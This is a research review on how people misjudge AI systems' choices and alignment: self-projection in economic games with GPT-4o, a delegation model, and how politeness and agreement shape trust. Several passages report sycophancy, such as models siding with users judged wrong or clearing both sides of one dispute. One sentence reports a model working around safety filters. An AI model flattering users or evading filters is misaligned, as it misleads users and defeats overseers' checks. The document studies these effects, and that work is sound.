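RPA measures distance but not direction, so it can treat a prediction that moves the wrong way as partly right. In the 100-token gamble, people bet about 32 tokens and GPT-4o bet about 12, but participants predicted on average that the AI would bet 36. They expected it to be slightly bolder than people when it was much more cautious. The task still scores 0.15, as if the average prediction had moved slightly towards the AI's choice. In the other eight tasks, the average prediction moved from the human choice towards the AI's, though never far.

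GPT-4o's choices differed from people's in several ways, with no single pattern. It was far more patient than people and far less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. Its bets also increased more than people's did when a gamble had a higher average return. The 100-token gamble returns 105 tokens on average for every 100 bet, and the 200-token gamble returns 125. GPT-4o bet 12% of its tokens on the first and 62% on the second, while people bet 32% and 46%.

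In all four sharing tasks, the AI was more generous than people, though it was giving away the user's tokens. Participants who overestimated its alignment in these tasks therefore expected it to be less generous than it was. A user who wants to keep the tokens has reason to mind this error, but people who worry about misplaced faith in AI usually have a different kind of error in mind.

The guessing game has little to do with values. Two-thirds of the participants' average guess was about 34, and GPT-4o's guess of 24 was closer to that than the typical participant's. Most users would be glad of an assistant that guessed better than they did. The low RPA in that game is therefore only weak evidence that people misjudged the AI's alignment, though it is evidence that they mispredicted its choices.

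### Expecting the AI to choose as oneself

Participants disagreed widely about what the chatbot would do, and their predictions tended to follow their own choices. To measure this, He and colleagues fitted a straight line to the answers in each task:

prediction for the AI = α + ρ × (own choice − average human choice)

Here α is the prediction expected from someone whose own choice was average. The coefficient ρ (rho) is how much the prediction rises when a person's own choice is one token higher. It would be 0 if people's own choices were unrelated to their predictions.

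When participants shared 100 tokens, the correlation (ρ) between what they gave and what they expected the AI to give was 0.35. On the fitted line, a participant who gave nothing would expect the AI to give about 22 tokens, while one who gave half would expect about 40. Both were predicting the same number, 48.94. Across the nine tasks, ρ ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, and chance alone was very unlikely to explain the correlation in any of them. It was lowest in the prisoner's dilemma, where people who cooperated expected the AI to cooperate about 15 percentage points more often than people who defected did.

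This is *self-projection*, the expectation that an AI will make the same choice one would make oneself. In the charity example, two donors using the same assistant would each be sure that it would favour the charity they prefer, one the hospice and the other the malaria charity.

Self-projection can make a prediction more accurate by luck. In the sharing tasks, generous participants came closer to GPT-4o's choice because it was generous too. Someone who knows little about how others behave can also reasonably treat their own choice as a clue to what is normal, and might expect a system trained on human writing to do the normal thing. But self-projection leads people with different preferences to expect different behaviour from a chatbot that treats them all alike.

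Participants had just made these choices themselves, so they may simply have repeated their answers when predicting the AI's. To check this, He and colleagues also asked for a prediction about sharing 200 tokens, a task that nobody had faced as a choice. For each extra token people had given away out of 100, they expected the AI to give 0.85 more out of 200. As a share of the total, the coefficient is about 0.42, in line with the other tasks. Their choice when sharing 100 tokens accounted for 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their bets in the two gambles accounted for only 4% and 1%. This suggests that people project a particular trait, such as generosity, rather than just a habit of giving high or low numbers.

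Participants couldn't literally copy their earlier answers to the unseen task, but they could still adapt them. Someone who remembers giving 30 tokens out of 100 can easily answer 60 out of 200. Every participant also made choices before making predictions, and having just thought about their own preferences may have strengthened the link between the two. Collecting predictions first would show how much.

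The coefficients also appear to be too low, because a single answer is a rough guide to how generous or cautious someone is, which weakens any correlation. When the researchers corrected for this using each person's answers to similar tasks, ρ rose to between 0.41 and 0.55 in the gambling and sharing tasks.

The two kinds of projection are separate. RPA and ρ added up to between 0.28 and 0.60, whereas they would add up to 1 if people only imagined a compromise between their own choice and the AI's real one. The researchers' model puts the remaining weight on the average human choice. For the 100-token sharing task, the weights are roughly 0.35 on the participant's own choice, 0.20 on the AI's real choice and 0.45 on the average human choice.

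### Predicting people instead

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the study with 300 new participants, who predicted the other participants' average choice instead of an AI's. The self-projection coefficient for AI averaged 0.87 times the coefficient for people, ranging from 0.63 to 1.24 times depending on the task. People therefore seem to project themselves onto a chatbot almost as strongly as onto a stranger.

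Their average predictions of other people, however, were much more accurate. In the 100-token sharing task, they expected others to give 23.93 tokens and the true figure was 20.13, whereas the earlier group had missed GPT-4o's choice by more than 17 tokens. People can project their own choices strongly onto others and still be accurate on average, because generous people guess too high, selfish people guess too low and the errors largely cancel. This brings the average guess close to the human average, which was far from GPT-4o's choice.

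A comparison of the two groups also casts doubt on the little insight into AI that the RPA scores seem to credit people with. In the four sharing tasks, these are the amounts by which the average prediction exceeded what participants gave themselves:

| Task | Prediction for the AI | Prediction for other people |
|---|---|---|
| Share 100 tokens | +4.4 | +3.8 |
| Share 300 tokens | +10.0 | +8.8 |
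| Share 100 tokens, doubled | +3.7 | +3.9 |
| Share 100 tokens, halved | +1.8 | +3.2 |

Participants expected both the AI and other people to be slightly more generous than they were themselves, so the RPA of 0.20 for sharing 100 tokens may not reflect any knowledge of AI. Their predictions about cooperation show faint signs of such knowledge. Participants expected the AI to cooperate 6 points less often than they did, while a second group, who predicted other people's choices, expected them to cooperate 1 point more often than they did themselves. The comparison is rough because the second group was older (44 on average, against 37) and gave less away.

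### Whether experience helps

He and colleagues found no sign that regular users make fewer of these errors, as would be expected if unfamiliarity caused them. Self-projection was not significantly weaker among people who used generative AI at least two days a week, and no different among those who paid for it. People who had used a text chatbot such as ChatGPT projected slightly more than those who had not. Neither frequent nor paying users predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately. A typical participant's predictions were off by about a third of the available range.

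Most people use chatbots to find information or to write, so they may learn little from ordinary use about how a chatbot would divide money or weigh a risk. The experiment also compared users with non-users at a single point in time, so it cannot show what a given person would learn from repeatedly watching an AI make such decisions.

About 11% of participants had copied text from the study's web page. Their errors in predicting GPT-4o's choices were about 15% smaller than other participants', perhaps because some of them had pasted the questions into a chatbot. Excluding them lowers the RPA scores to between 0.05 and 0.17.

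Participants also rated the statement that decisions made by AI are on average similar to those made by humans. Those who agreed made predictions about 8% more accurate than the rest, which is odd if the error comes from believing that AI is similar to humans. Part of the explanation may be that they expected the AI to be more generous. They predicted that it would share about 21 more of 300 tokens than other participants did, which was closer to the 143 that GPT-4o shared. People can evidently agree that AI decides much as humans do without having the typical human choice in mind. General questions about perceived alignment, like those in most surveys, may therefore be a poor guide to what people expect an AI to do.

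### Predicting what an AI can do

Research on beliefs about capability has found a similar tendency to treat AI as a kind of person. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used 414 school mathematics problems, of which ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly. It did about equally well on problems that people find easy and those they find hard. The researchers then paid 911 people to estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems.

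Participants' estimates of ChatGPT's chance of solving a math problem averaged 80%, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when its actual success rate was close to 80% at every difficulty level. They had assumed that what is hard for people is hard for an AI. If a poll had asked only about ChatGPT's overall mathematical ability, the public would have appeared well informed and this error would have gone unnoticed. Polls about overall alignment could have the same problem if people overestimate how aligned AI is on some questions and underestimate it on others.

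The assumption also affected how people judged ChatGPT from examples of its answers. A failure on an easy problem lowered their opinion of it more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised it more than a success on an easy one. This is a sensible way to judge a pupil, whose mistakes in simple sums are a bad sign, but it was misleading for ChatGPT, whose failures were unrelated to how hard people find a problem.

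Dreyfuss and Raux found the same reaction outside mathematics, with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents some of its real mistakes. All the answers were useless, but one group saw mistakes that a person might plausibly make, while the other saw stranger ones. In the researchers' example, someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, and advice on where to install the seat is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. After seeing the stranger mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so people were turning away from a good system because its errors were unlike their own.

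This kind of projection depends partly on presentation. In another experiment, participants repeatedly assigned math problems to a human or an AI and saw the results. The AI was better at hard problems and humans at easy ones, so the best policy was to give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to the human. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything. When the researchers described it as a "black box", 15% did. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

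In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied a much wider range of questions. They showed people how a language model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their estimate of its chance of answering another correctly. The 18,972 responses covered 79 subjects, from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, because people saw no connection between the two.

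When people did see a connection, it could mislead them. For example, Llama-2, a model Meta released in 2023, correctly answered a question about the philosopher David Hume's theory of morality. People who saw this became more confident that the model could say which of two acts was clearly wrong: stabbing someone, or taking away a son's games for skipping school. But it got that question wrong. Its knowledge of ethics, a capability, was a poor guide to its moral judgment.

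Vafa and colleagues also estimated how well eight models would meet such expectations. GPT-4, the most capable, did best if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely than not to be right. It did worst if they required 99% confidence, because its good answers made people too sure of it. The scores at that threshold differed little, however, from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model, and this part of the study used beliefs generated by a program trained to imitate the survey responses. In a small direct comparison, with 585 pairs of questions from two subjects, people were better at judging whether another person would answer correctly than whether a language model would.

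The models in both studies are long out of date, so their failures are no guide to how current models fail, but the way people reason from one answer to the next may persist. People can also be slow to revise their beliefs about an AI. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that participants who saw evidence of an AI's accuracy revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would require.

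People don't always expect an AI to behave like a person, though. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player version of the guessing game, once against other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other would all choose zero. The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the AI models, and some of those who chose zero explained that they expected the models to reason well. The students expected the models to choose lower numbers than people would, but both models picked 50, which was higher than the students' own averages.

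That result is hard to reconcile with the American participants' expectation that an AI would guess almost exactly what they guessed themselves. The difference may come from who took part. Most of the change in the students' play came from those with strong strategic reasoning, about one in six of the sample, and a national average could easily hide such a group. The measures also differ, because the students' beliefs have to be inferred from how they played. Any number below 50 would have beaten both models, so the students' mistake did not hurt their results.

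### Other models and other choices

How badly people mispredict an AI depends on which AI it is. In the 100-token sharing task, which He and colleagues also gave to three other models available at the time, GPT-4o gave away 49 tokens, GPT-4o mini 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash none. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 10% of the time, GPT-4o mini 93%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 50%. Participants were predicting the choices of an unnamed chatbot, so even an expert's prediction could not have been right for all four models.

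The RPA scores range from 0.03 to 0.94. In five of the 27 comparisons with the additional models, the average prediction was closer to the AI's choice than to the human one. Some of these scores mean very little because the AI and people made almost the same choice. For example, when each token was worth half as much to the stranger, GPT-4o mini gave away 27.93 tokens and people gave 27.89.

It might be fairer to compare people's beliefs about "an AI chatbot" with the average of the four models. Calculated that way from the published figures, RPA ranges from 0.09 to 0.49. It is still below 0.5 in every task, so the finding does not depend entirely on the choice of GPT-4o, but the error looks considerably smaller in some tasks.

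GPT-4o was also generous in other economic games. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* describes an analysis of its play that put its aversion to being better off than the other player at 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested favoured equal splits and disliked inequality more than people typically do. They could change these preferences by rewording the prompt, for instance to hide the social setting. Models can also be generous for other reasons. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) studied a game in which the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, and found that the models' most generous offers reflected the risk of rejection.

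The wording of the questions may have affected the prisoner's dilemma results too. Cooperation was always option A, and Oh and Demberg's work on moral dilemmas showed that labels alone can change a model's answer, so GPT-4o's 10% cooperation rate could partly reflect a preference for the letter B. The models also had to answer immediately, and might have chosen differently if they had worked through the problem first.

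The results of the economic games may also not apply to other kinds of decision, because the sums were mostly worth 10 to 30 cents and the participants were Americans who regularly take part in online studies. More importantly, expecting an AI to choose as people do is sometimes correct. In Machidon and colleagues' moral cases, for example, someone who expected the leading models to give the majority's verdict would usually have been right.

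The self-projection result depends less on any one model because its calculation doesn't use the AI's actual choice. He et al. therefore consider it their main discovery and expect it to hold for models after GPT-4o. Self-projection could become less of an error if assistants learn their users' preferences, since people would then have good reason to expect an assistant to choose as they would. The question would then be whether they overestimate the similarity.

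No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with a 2026 model. The closest evidence comes from studies with different aims. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, and chatted with it during the game. At first they cooperated with it about as much as earlier participants had cooperated with one another. That fits the idea that people begin by treating an AI as they would a person, but the researchers measured how people played, not what they expected the AI to do.

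*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) addresses personal alignment more directly. Participants could hand decisions to one of two AI agents, one that had learned their preferences from their past choices and one that had learned them from a description in their own words. They also estimated how often each agent would choose as they would. About three-quarters of them conveyed their preferences at least as well through their choices as through their descriptions, but many misjudged which agent matched them better, or by how much. Even people who rightly favoured the agent trained on their choices greatly overestimated its advantage. 82% handed their decisions to an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, so people usually chose which AI to rely on based on their beliefs about alignment, even when those beliefs were mistaken.

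## How misjudged alignment leads to too much delegation

He and colleagues asked people to predict an AI's choices but never let the AI decide for them. To work out what harm wrong predictions could cause, they built a mathematical model of *delegation*, in which a person chooses whether to let an AI make a decision for them. In the model, people who overestimate an AI's alignment hand over too many decisions and can end up worse off than if they had no AI.

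### Three ways to make a decision

Suppose a charity asks a donor for money. In the model, the best gift is ω + θ, where ω (omega) is the charity's effectiveness and θ (theta) is the donor's generosity, both measured relative to the average. Any other gift brings a loss equal to the square of its distance from the best one, so an error of 2 is four times as bad as an error of 1. The donor knows θ but not ω, which varies across charities with variance σ².

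The donor can give a default amount that would suit an average charity. They can spend time and effort, measured by c, studying the charity and then give the right amount. Or they can delegate to the AI, which takes no time or effort. The AI has information about the charity's effectiveness but none about the donor, and it gives ω + b, where b is the AI's *bias*, the difference between its choice and what the average person would want.

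Donors who misjudge the AI expect it to give ω + rb + ρθ instead. They foresee only a share, r, of its bias, and they expect it to share part of their own taste, ρθ. Someone who understood the AI perfectly would have an r of 1 and a ρ of 0, whereas in the experiment r was at most 0.20 and ρ was clearly above zero. These are the average losses from each option, if the AI's bias does not lean in one direction overall:

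| Option | Gift | Loss the donor expects | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | θ | σ² | σ² |
| Study | ω + θ | c | c |
| Delegate | ω + b | r²b² + (1 − ρ)²θ² | b² + θ² |

The donor delegates when the loss they expect from the AI is smaller than both the loss from the default and the cost of studying:

r²b² + (1 − ρ)²θ² < the smaller of σ² and c

The left side shrinks as r falls and as ρ rises. Both kinds of projection therefore make people more willing to delegate or leave their willingness unchanged. In the fuller version of the model, studying may leave some doubt about the charity. This doubt makes studying less worthwhile and gives people more reason to delegate when they find a problem hard to understand.

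Delegating to a misaligned AI can be the best choice. If σ² is 1, an average donor loses 0.64 by using an AI with a bias of 0.8. This is better than the default, and better than studying if the loss from studying is more than 0.64. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting. It finds that delegating particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned AI can be rational if the AI is accurate enough, but that delegating every problem requires near-perfect alignment.

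### How a better-aligned AI can do more harm

Take a donor of average generosity, so that θ is 0, who foresees half of the AI's bias. Let σ² be 1, which makes the loss from the default 1 as well. The table compares two AI systems that this donor might have:

| | Bias of 2.1 | Bias of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss the donor expects from delegating | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| True loss from delegating | 4.41 | 3.61 |
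| When the donor delegates | Never | When studying costs more than 0.90 |

With the more biased AI, the donor foresees a bias of 1.05 and expects to lose 1.10. The default looks better, so they never use this AI and never lose more than 1. With the less biased AI, they foresee a bias of 0.95 and expect to lose 0.90. They therefore delegate whenever studying would lose them more than 0.90, but they actually lose 3.61 each time they delegate. A donor who foresaw the full bias would use neither AI, so the reduction in bias would not affect them.

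If the cost of studying were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, replacing the worse AI with the better one would raise the misjudging donor's average loss from 0.75 to 2.18. The loss rises because the donor responds by delegating far too much. It would not rise if they delegated exactly as often as before.

This donor will sometimes use any AI with a bias below 2, although the default is better than every AI with a bias above 1. At an r of 0.20, harmful systems with a bias anywhere from 1 to 5 still attract users. A system with a bias of 4.9 would look slightly better than the default but cause a true loss of 24. It is unknown whether real chatbots fall in this range, because the experiment did not compare their bias with how much people's decision problems vary.

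### People with unusual tastes

Self-projection can cause harm even when the AI has no bias and always chooses what suits the average person. Suppose ρ is 0.4 and σ² is still 1. A donor whose taste is 1.5 units from the average expects the AI to miss their best gift by 0.9, for a loss of 0.81. They delegate when studying costs more than 0.81, but their true loss from delegating is 2.25. A donor 1.8 units from the average expects the AI to miss by 1.08, for a loss of 1.17. They therefore never delegate and never lose more than 1, which is better than the first donor does by delegating.

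Someone devoted to hospices may realise that a general-purpose assistant would not donate their money as they would. A donor with a milder preference for hospices is more likely to trust the assistant and regret the result. Donors closer to the average can therefore fare worse than those further from it. This would not happen if people judged the AI correctly, because an AI that suits the average person is less suitable for people further from the average.

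In this example, only donors between 1 and 1.67 units from the average sometimes use an AI they should never use. They would make up about 22% of the population if tastes followed a bell curve and varied as much as the decision problems do. Closer to the average, the mistake does little harm. A donor 0.5 units away delegates once studying costs more than 0.09, but should do so only once it costs more than 0.25.

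He and colleagues point out that θ can also stand for the personal preferences that remain after an AI has adapted to its user. Partial personalisation could therefore backfire in the same way. If an assistant learned enough about the donor 1.8 units away to shrink the gap to 1.5, the donor would be tempted to delegate and would incur a loss of 2.25.

### What the result depends on

The model covers a single decision with no feedback, so people cannot learn from their mistakes. In the example with a bias of 1.9, the donor would only have to foresee 53% of the bias instead of 50% to stop delegating, but someone who began by foreseeing 20% would have to learn much more. Learning may also be difficult, because a donor who delegates never finds out how effective the charity was and so cannot easily tell that the gift was wrong. He and colleagues leave open whether self-projection would last.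 In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people revised their beliefs slowly, which suggests that it might, although that study concerned beliefs about an AI's accuracy.

Delegation is also free in the model, but a small fee can protect people from their own misjudgment. A fee of 0.10 would deter the donor from delegating to the AI with a bias of 1.9, saving them from a loss of 3.61. For a donor with an r of 0.20, however, the fee would have to be about 0.86. Making an assistant cheaper and easier to use can therefore harm people who misjudge it.

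Many real assistants propose a choice and wait for approval, an option the model leaves out. If the bias is the same in every problem, a person who sees the proposal can correct for the part they foresee. With a bias of 1.9 and an r of 0.5, they would subtract 0.95, which would reduce their loss from 3.61 to 0.90. But they would believe they had corrected the whole error, so they would see no reason to study even an easy problem.

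The prediction of too much delegation also depends on people underestimating the AI's bias. If the bias were 0.8, someone who overestimated it by half would expect a loss of 1.44 instead of the true 0.64, and would never use the AI. If the Americans who tell pollsters that they distrust AI act on that distrust, some may be delegating too little.

The model concerns private decisions, in which the person who delegates bears the whole loss. It does not itself predict anyone's views on regulation.

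### Whether people delegate more to an AI they expect to agree with them

No published experiment appears to have measured how much people project onto an AI and then let those people choose whether to delegate a decision to it. Studies that test parts of the idea have produced mixed results.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, people's beliefs about alignment affected which of two AI agents they used. But among participants whose paid lottery choices one agent matched better than the other, only 56% picked the better match, which is not distinguishable from guessing. Picking the worse match probably made little difference on average, since the two agents matched people's choices 74% and 71% of the time. Because all 267 participants had to pick one of the agents, their choices don't show whether believing an AI is aligned makes people delegate in the first place.

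The effect is harder to find when people can choose to make the decision themselves. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play games for money, in which ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players. For some people, chosen at random, ChatGPT's decisions reflected the player's answers to seven personality questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. This personalisation raised ratings of how well the AI's decisions matched those of the person it acted for, from 1.54 to 1.94 on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet people delegated 39% of decisions to the personalised version and 40% to the ordinary one. With nearly 2,000 people in the comparison, a true increase of more than about two percentage points is unlikely.

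That is evidence against a strong link between perceived alignment and delegation, but participants were rating how well the AI represented the other player, and may have thought differently about how well it represented them. Even the personalised version scored just below the middle of the scale, so perhaps few people trusted it enough to change their behaviour. Dvorak and colleagues also found that people were less cooperative and less trusting towards a player whose decision the AI had made, and that players delegated slightly more often when others could not tell (41% compared with 38%).

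Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested alignment with people's values more directly, though without real consequences. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values and then showed them three AI advisors responding to eight everyday dilemmas. One advisor recommended the option the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

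When asked whose advice they would want on such a dilemma, participants most often chose the advisor that recommended the opposite option (40% of the time). They then considered new tasks, such as dividing a charity donation or screening job candidates. They would consult no advisor for 12% of these choices and would let none act for them in 38%. When they let one act, they chose each of the three about equally often. Sharing a participant's values gave an advisor no detectable advantage, though the sample is too small to rule out differences of around ten percentage points. Nobody told participants which advisor shared their values, so they may also not have noticed.

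Drawing attention to an AI's values can make people rely on it less. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts with an AI that suggested words. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, taken from GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions. Across three versions of this treatment, the AI's share of the text fell by about 20% on average. The fall was statistically clear in only one version, where the share went from 36% to 24%.

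Among people who saw the chart, those whose values differed more from the AI's used less of its text, which fits the idea that perceived misalignment discourages reliance. But showing people their own values beside the AI's, which should have made any mismatch plainer, did not reduce reliance further. The chart may have worked mainly by reminding people that an AI can have a slant. Accepting a suggested phrase also delegates much less than letting an AI make a decision.

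People sometimes prefer an AI because they expect it to differ from humans. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants favoured AI more for checking that people follow moral rules than for making moral decisions itself, and one reason they gave was that AI has no ulterior motives. Belief in an AI's capability has a clearer effect. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports that participants who were more confident that the AI would be correct were substantially more likely to delegate to it, especially in a grammar task. Trust also seems to matter. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for users. People who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, but many still wanted to supervise it or have the final say.

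### What people let AI agents do

The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports the same caution internationally. For the sixth round of the Global Dialogues, the project surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations, such as handling money or suggesting medical treatment, even if asking made the agents slower. Hardly anyone delegated financial matters to AI. Among people who used AI for work every day, 94% wanted a human to step in when it made a mistake.

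In this round, 38% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, close to the 36.6% the Collective Intelligence Project found in the ninth round. Many of that 38% must be unwilling to let AI spend their money.

The Collective Intelligence Project developed the sixth round together with a public forum on AI agents whose partners included Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that after discussion at the forum, 503 people from the United States and India supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for complex medical and financial ones. They became more open to agents acting independently if users had safeguards such as final approval.

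In a global survey by the consultancy EY, 16% of respondents said they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the previous six months, and 10% had used agents to buy products. The survey did not report how closely people expected an agent's choices to match their own, so it cannot show whether the people who delegate are the ones who overestimate AI's alignment.

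## Why an AI system can look aligned to its users

Users cannot inspect a chatbot's aims, so they judge it by how it talks, whether it agrees with them, and what they already believe about machines and the companies that build them. Any of these could make a system look more aligned than it is, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Politeness and social habits

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves argued that people apply the same social rules to computers as to one another, a theory known as CASA ("computers are social actors"). *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) sets out their reasoning. For most of human history, anything that praised or answered people was alive and usually human, so Nass and Reeves thought that people react socially to machines automatically, without needing to believe that the machines have minds.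 If so, a chatbot that apologises and asks after a sick parent will seem to mean well, even to a user who would say that it has no intentions.

In a 1994 experiment, a computer taught people some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. People who evaluated the computer on the same machine gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who used an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5, as if the first group were being polite to the computer. Each group had only ten people. When Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 people, both groups gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people stop treating a technology socially once it is familiar, and that this will happen with chatbots too. But the replication used a plain desktop computer that never called itself "I", so it is weak evidence about machines that hold a conversation.

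Chatbots currently draw social reactions from people. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries talked to GPT-4o for about four minutes. Although everyone knew it was a chatbot, 78% rated it empathetic and 75% rated it conscious. When participants explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, they mostly mentioned the flow of the conversation, the chatbot's grasp of their point of view and its speed. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned morality or consciousness. The high ratings may therefore reflect the chatbot's conversational skill more than any belief about its values.

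In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, some participants talked to a warm, informal version with a human name and others to a plain, factual one. Participants rated the warm version 0.39 points more human on a five-point scale. It did not raise trust in every country, whether the researchers measured trust with questions or with a game played for money. Features that raised trust in one country could lower it in another, which is hard to explain if trust is a universal reflex.

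The evidence on politeness is more favourable to the theory. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites a review in which people trusted polite systems more, especially in health care and education. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) adds that this happens even when the courtesy serves no social purpose. But people can trust a polite system because it seems competent, so these findings don't establish that users mistake politeness for good will.

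### Agreement and flattery

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, flatter them and avoid challenging them, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. Sycophancy could easily make a chatbot seem more aligned, because a user who hears that they were right has some reason to think the chatbot shares their values.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case. On average, the eleven AI models they tested sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

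Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Participants then rated the chatbot on *moral trust*, which combines ratings of whether it is moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it has integrity and goodwill. This measure is closer to perceived alignment than most measures of trust are. The version that took the user's side scored 9% higher on moral trust. It also scored 8% higher on capability and reliability, so agreement improved participants' opinion of the chatbot in general, not only of its values.

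Nobody in this experiment talked to a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from people disliking the chatbot that condemned them rather than liking the one that approved of them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included an ordinary assistant in their comparison. They randomly assigned 200 Americans to discuss three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy before agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. The researchers also ran each version through standard tests:

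| Version | Correct after repeated pushback | Cleared both sides of the same dispute | Discussions that left users less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 19.4% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 24.6% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | 9.7% |

The third column comes from 1,591 disputes, each described once from each side. In about a quarter of them, the ordinary version told whichever side was describing the dispute that they were not at fault. If both people in such a dispute had consulted it separately, each could have concluded that the assistant shared their sense of right and wrong.

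Participants rated their trust in the ordinary version at 4.26 out of 5 and in the accuracy-first version at 3.73. They did not trust the sycophantic versions significantly more than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already so agreeable. Participants also found the accuracy-first version less respectful than the others. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately, so it is unclear whether participants trusted this version less because it disagreed with them or because it sounded cold.

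Two other experiments did vary them separately, and both suggest that flattery works best when it isn't obvious. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) tested 224 people with a chatbot that either complimented them or used a neutral tone, and either moved towards their position or kept its own. Moving towards the user's position raised trust in the neutral chatbot but lowered trust in the one that gave compliments.

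Cheng and colleagues found something similar when 804 people read advice about an imagined dispute. When the advice was written in a plain style, readers rated it about 0.6 points higher for moral trust, on a scale from 0 to 7, if it took their side than if it didn't. When it was written in the style of a close friend, the preprint's estimates imply that taking their side made almost no difference. Readers may see warmth combined with agreement as an attempt to please. The result also counts against the idea that users simply take friendliness for good will.

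Sycophancy may also make people more certain of their beliefs. In the Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 44.5% of people felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI and only 4.8% felt less certain. AI was about a third as likely as social media to cause doubt. These are self-reports, though, and someone who has just checked a fact with a chatbot may be right to feel more certain.

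Experiments give some support to the link with sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues studied conversations about divisive political subjects. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, people stated their views on a topic such as gun control and then talked to a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions. Validating chatbots made people more certain and more extreme, and those that challenged them had the opposite effect. The chatbots' one-sided choice of facts caused the change in certainty, while the validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

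Naveed and Fain's participants also became more confident, by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. But this increase did not differ significantly between the four versions, and putting an opinion into words may itself make people surer of it. The 44.5% figure therefore does not measure how much sycophancy affects people.

Sycophancy is probably not the main cause of self-projection. A chatbot that agrees with everyone does give each user reason to think it is like them, but if this were the main cause, regular users should project much more than other people, and He and colleagues found little difference.

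### Software that only follows instructions

About two in five Americans think that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do. To someone who believes this, misalignment can seem impossible. The belief fits traditional software, in which programmers write out each step. But a language model learns its behaviour from examples, and it may do things its developers never intended. Anthropic, for example, found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety filters.

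An AI system could obey every instruction and still be misaligned. If a donor tells an assistant to give money where it will save the most lives, the assistant obeys by giving it all to a malaria charity, even if the donor assumed that a local hospice would get some.

The evidence that this belief makes AI look aligned is indirect. Surveys measure how many people hold the belief but not what they conclude from it, and some of those people may worry a great deal about what criminals will tell AI to do. The belief is also hard to reconcile with Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' finding that 75% of participants rated a chatbot conscious.

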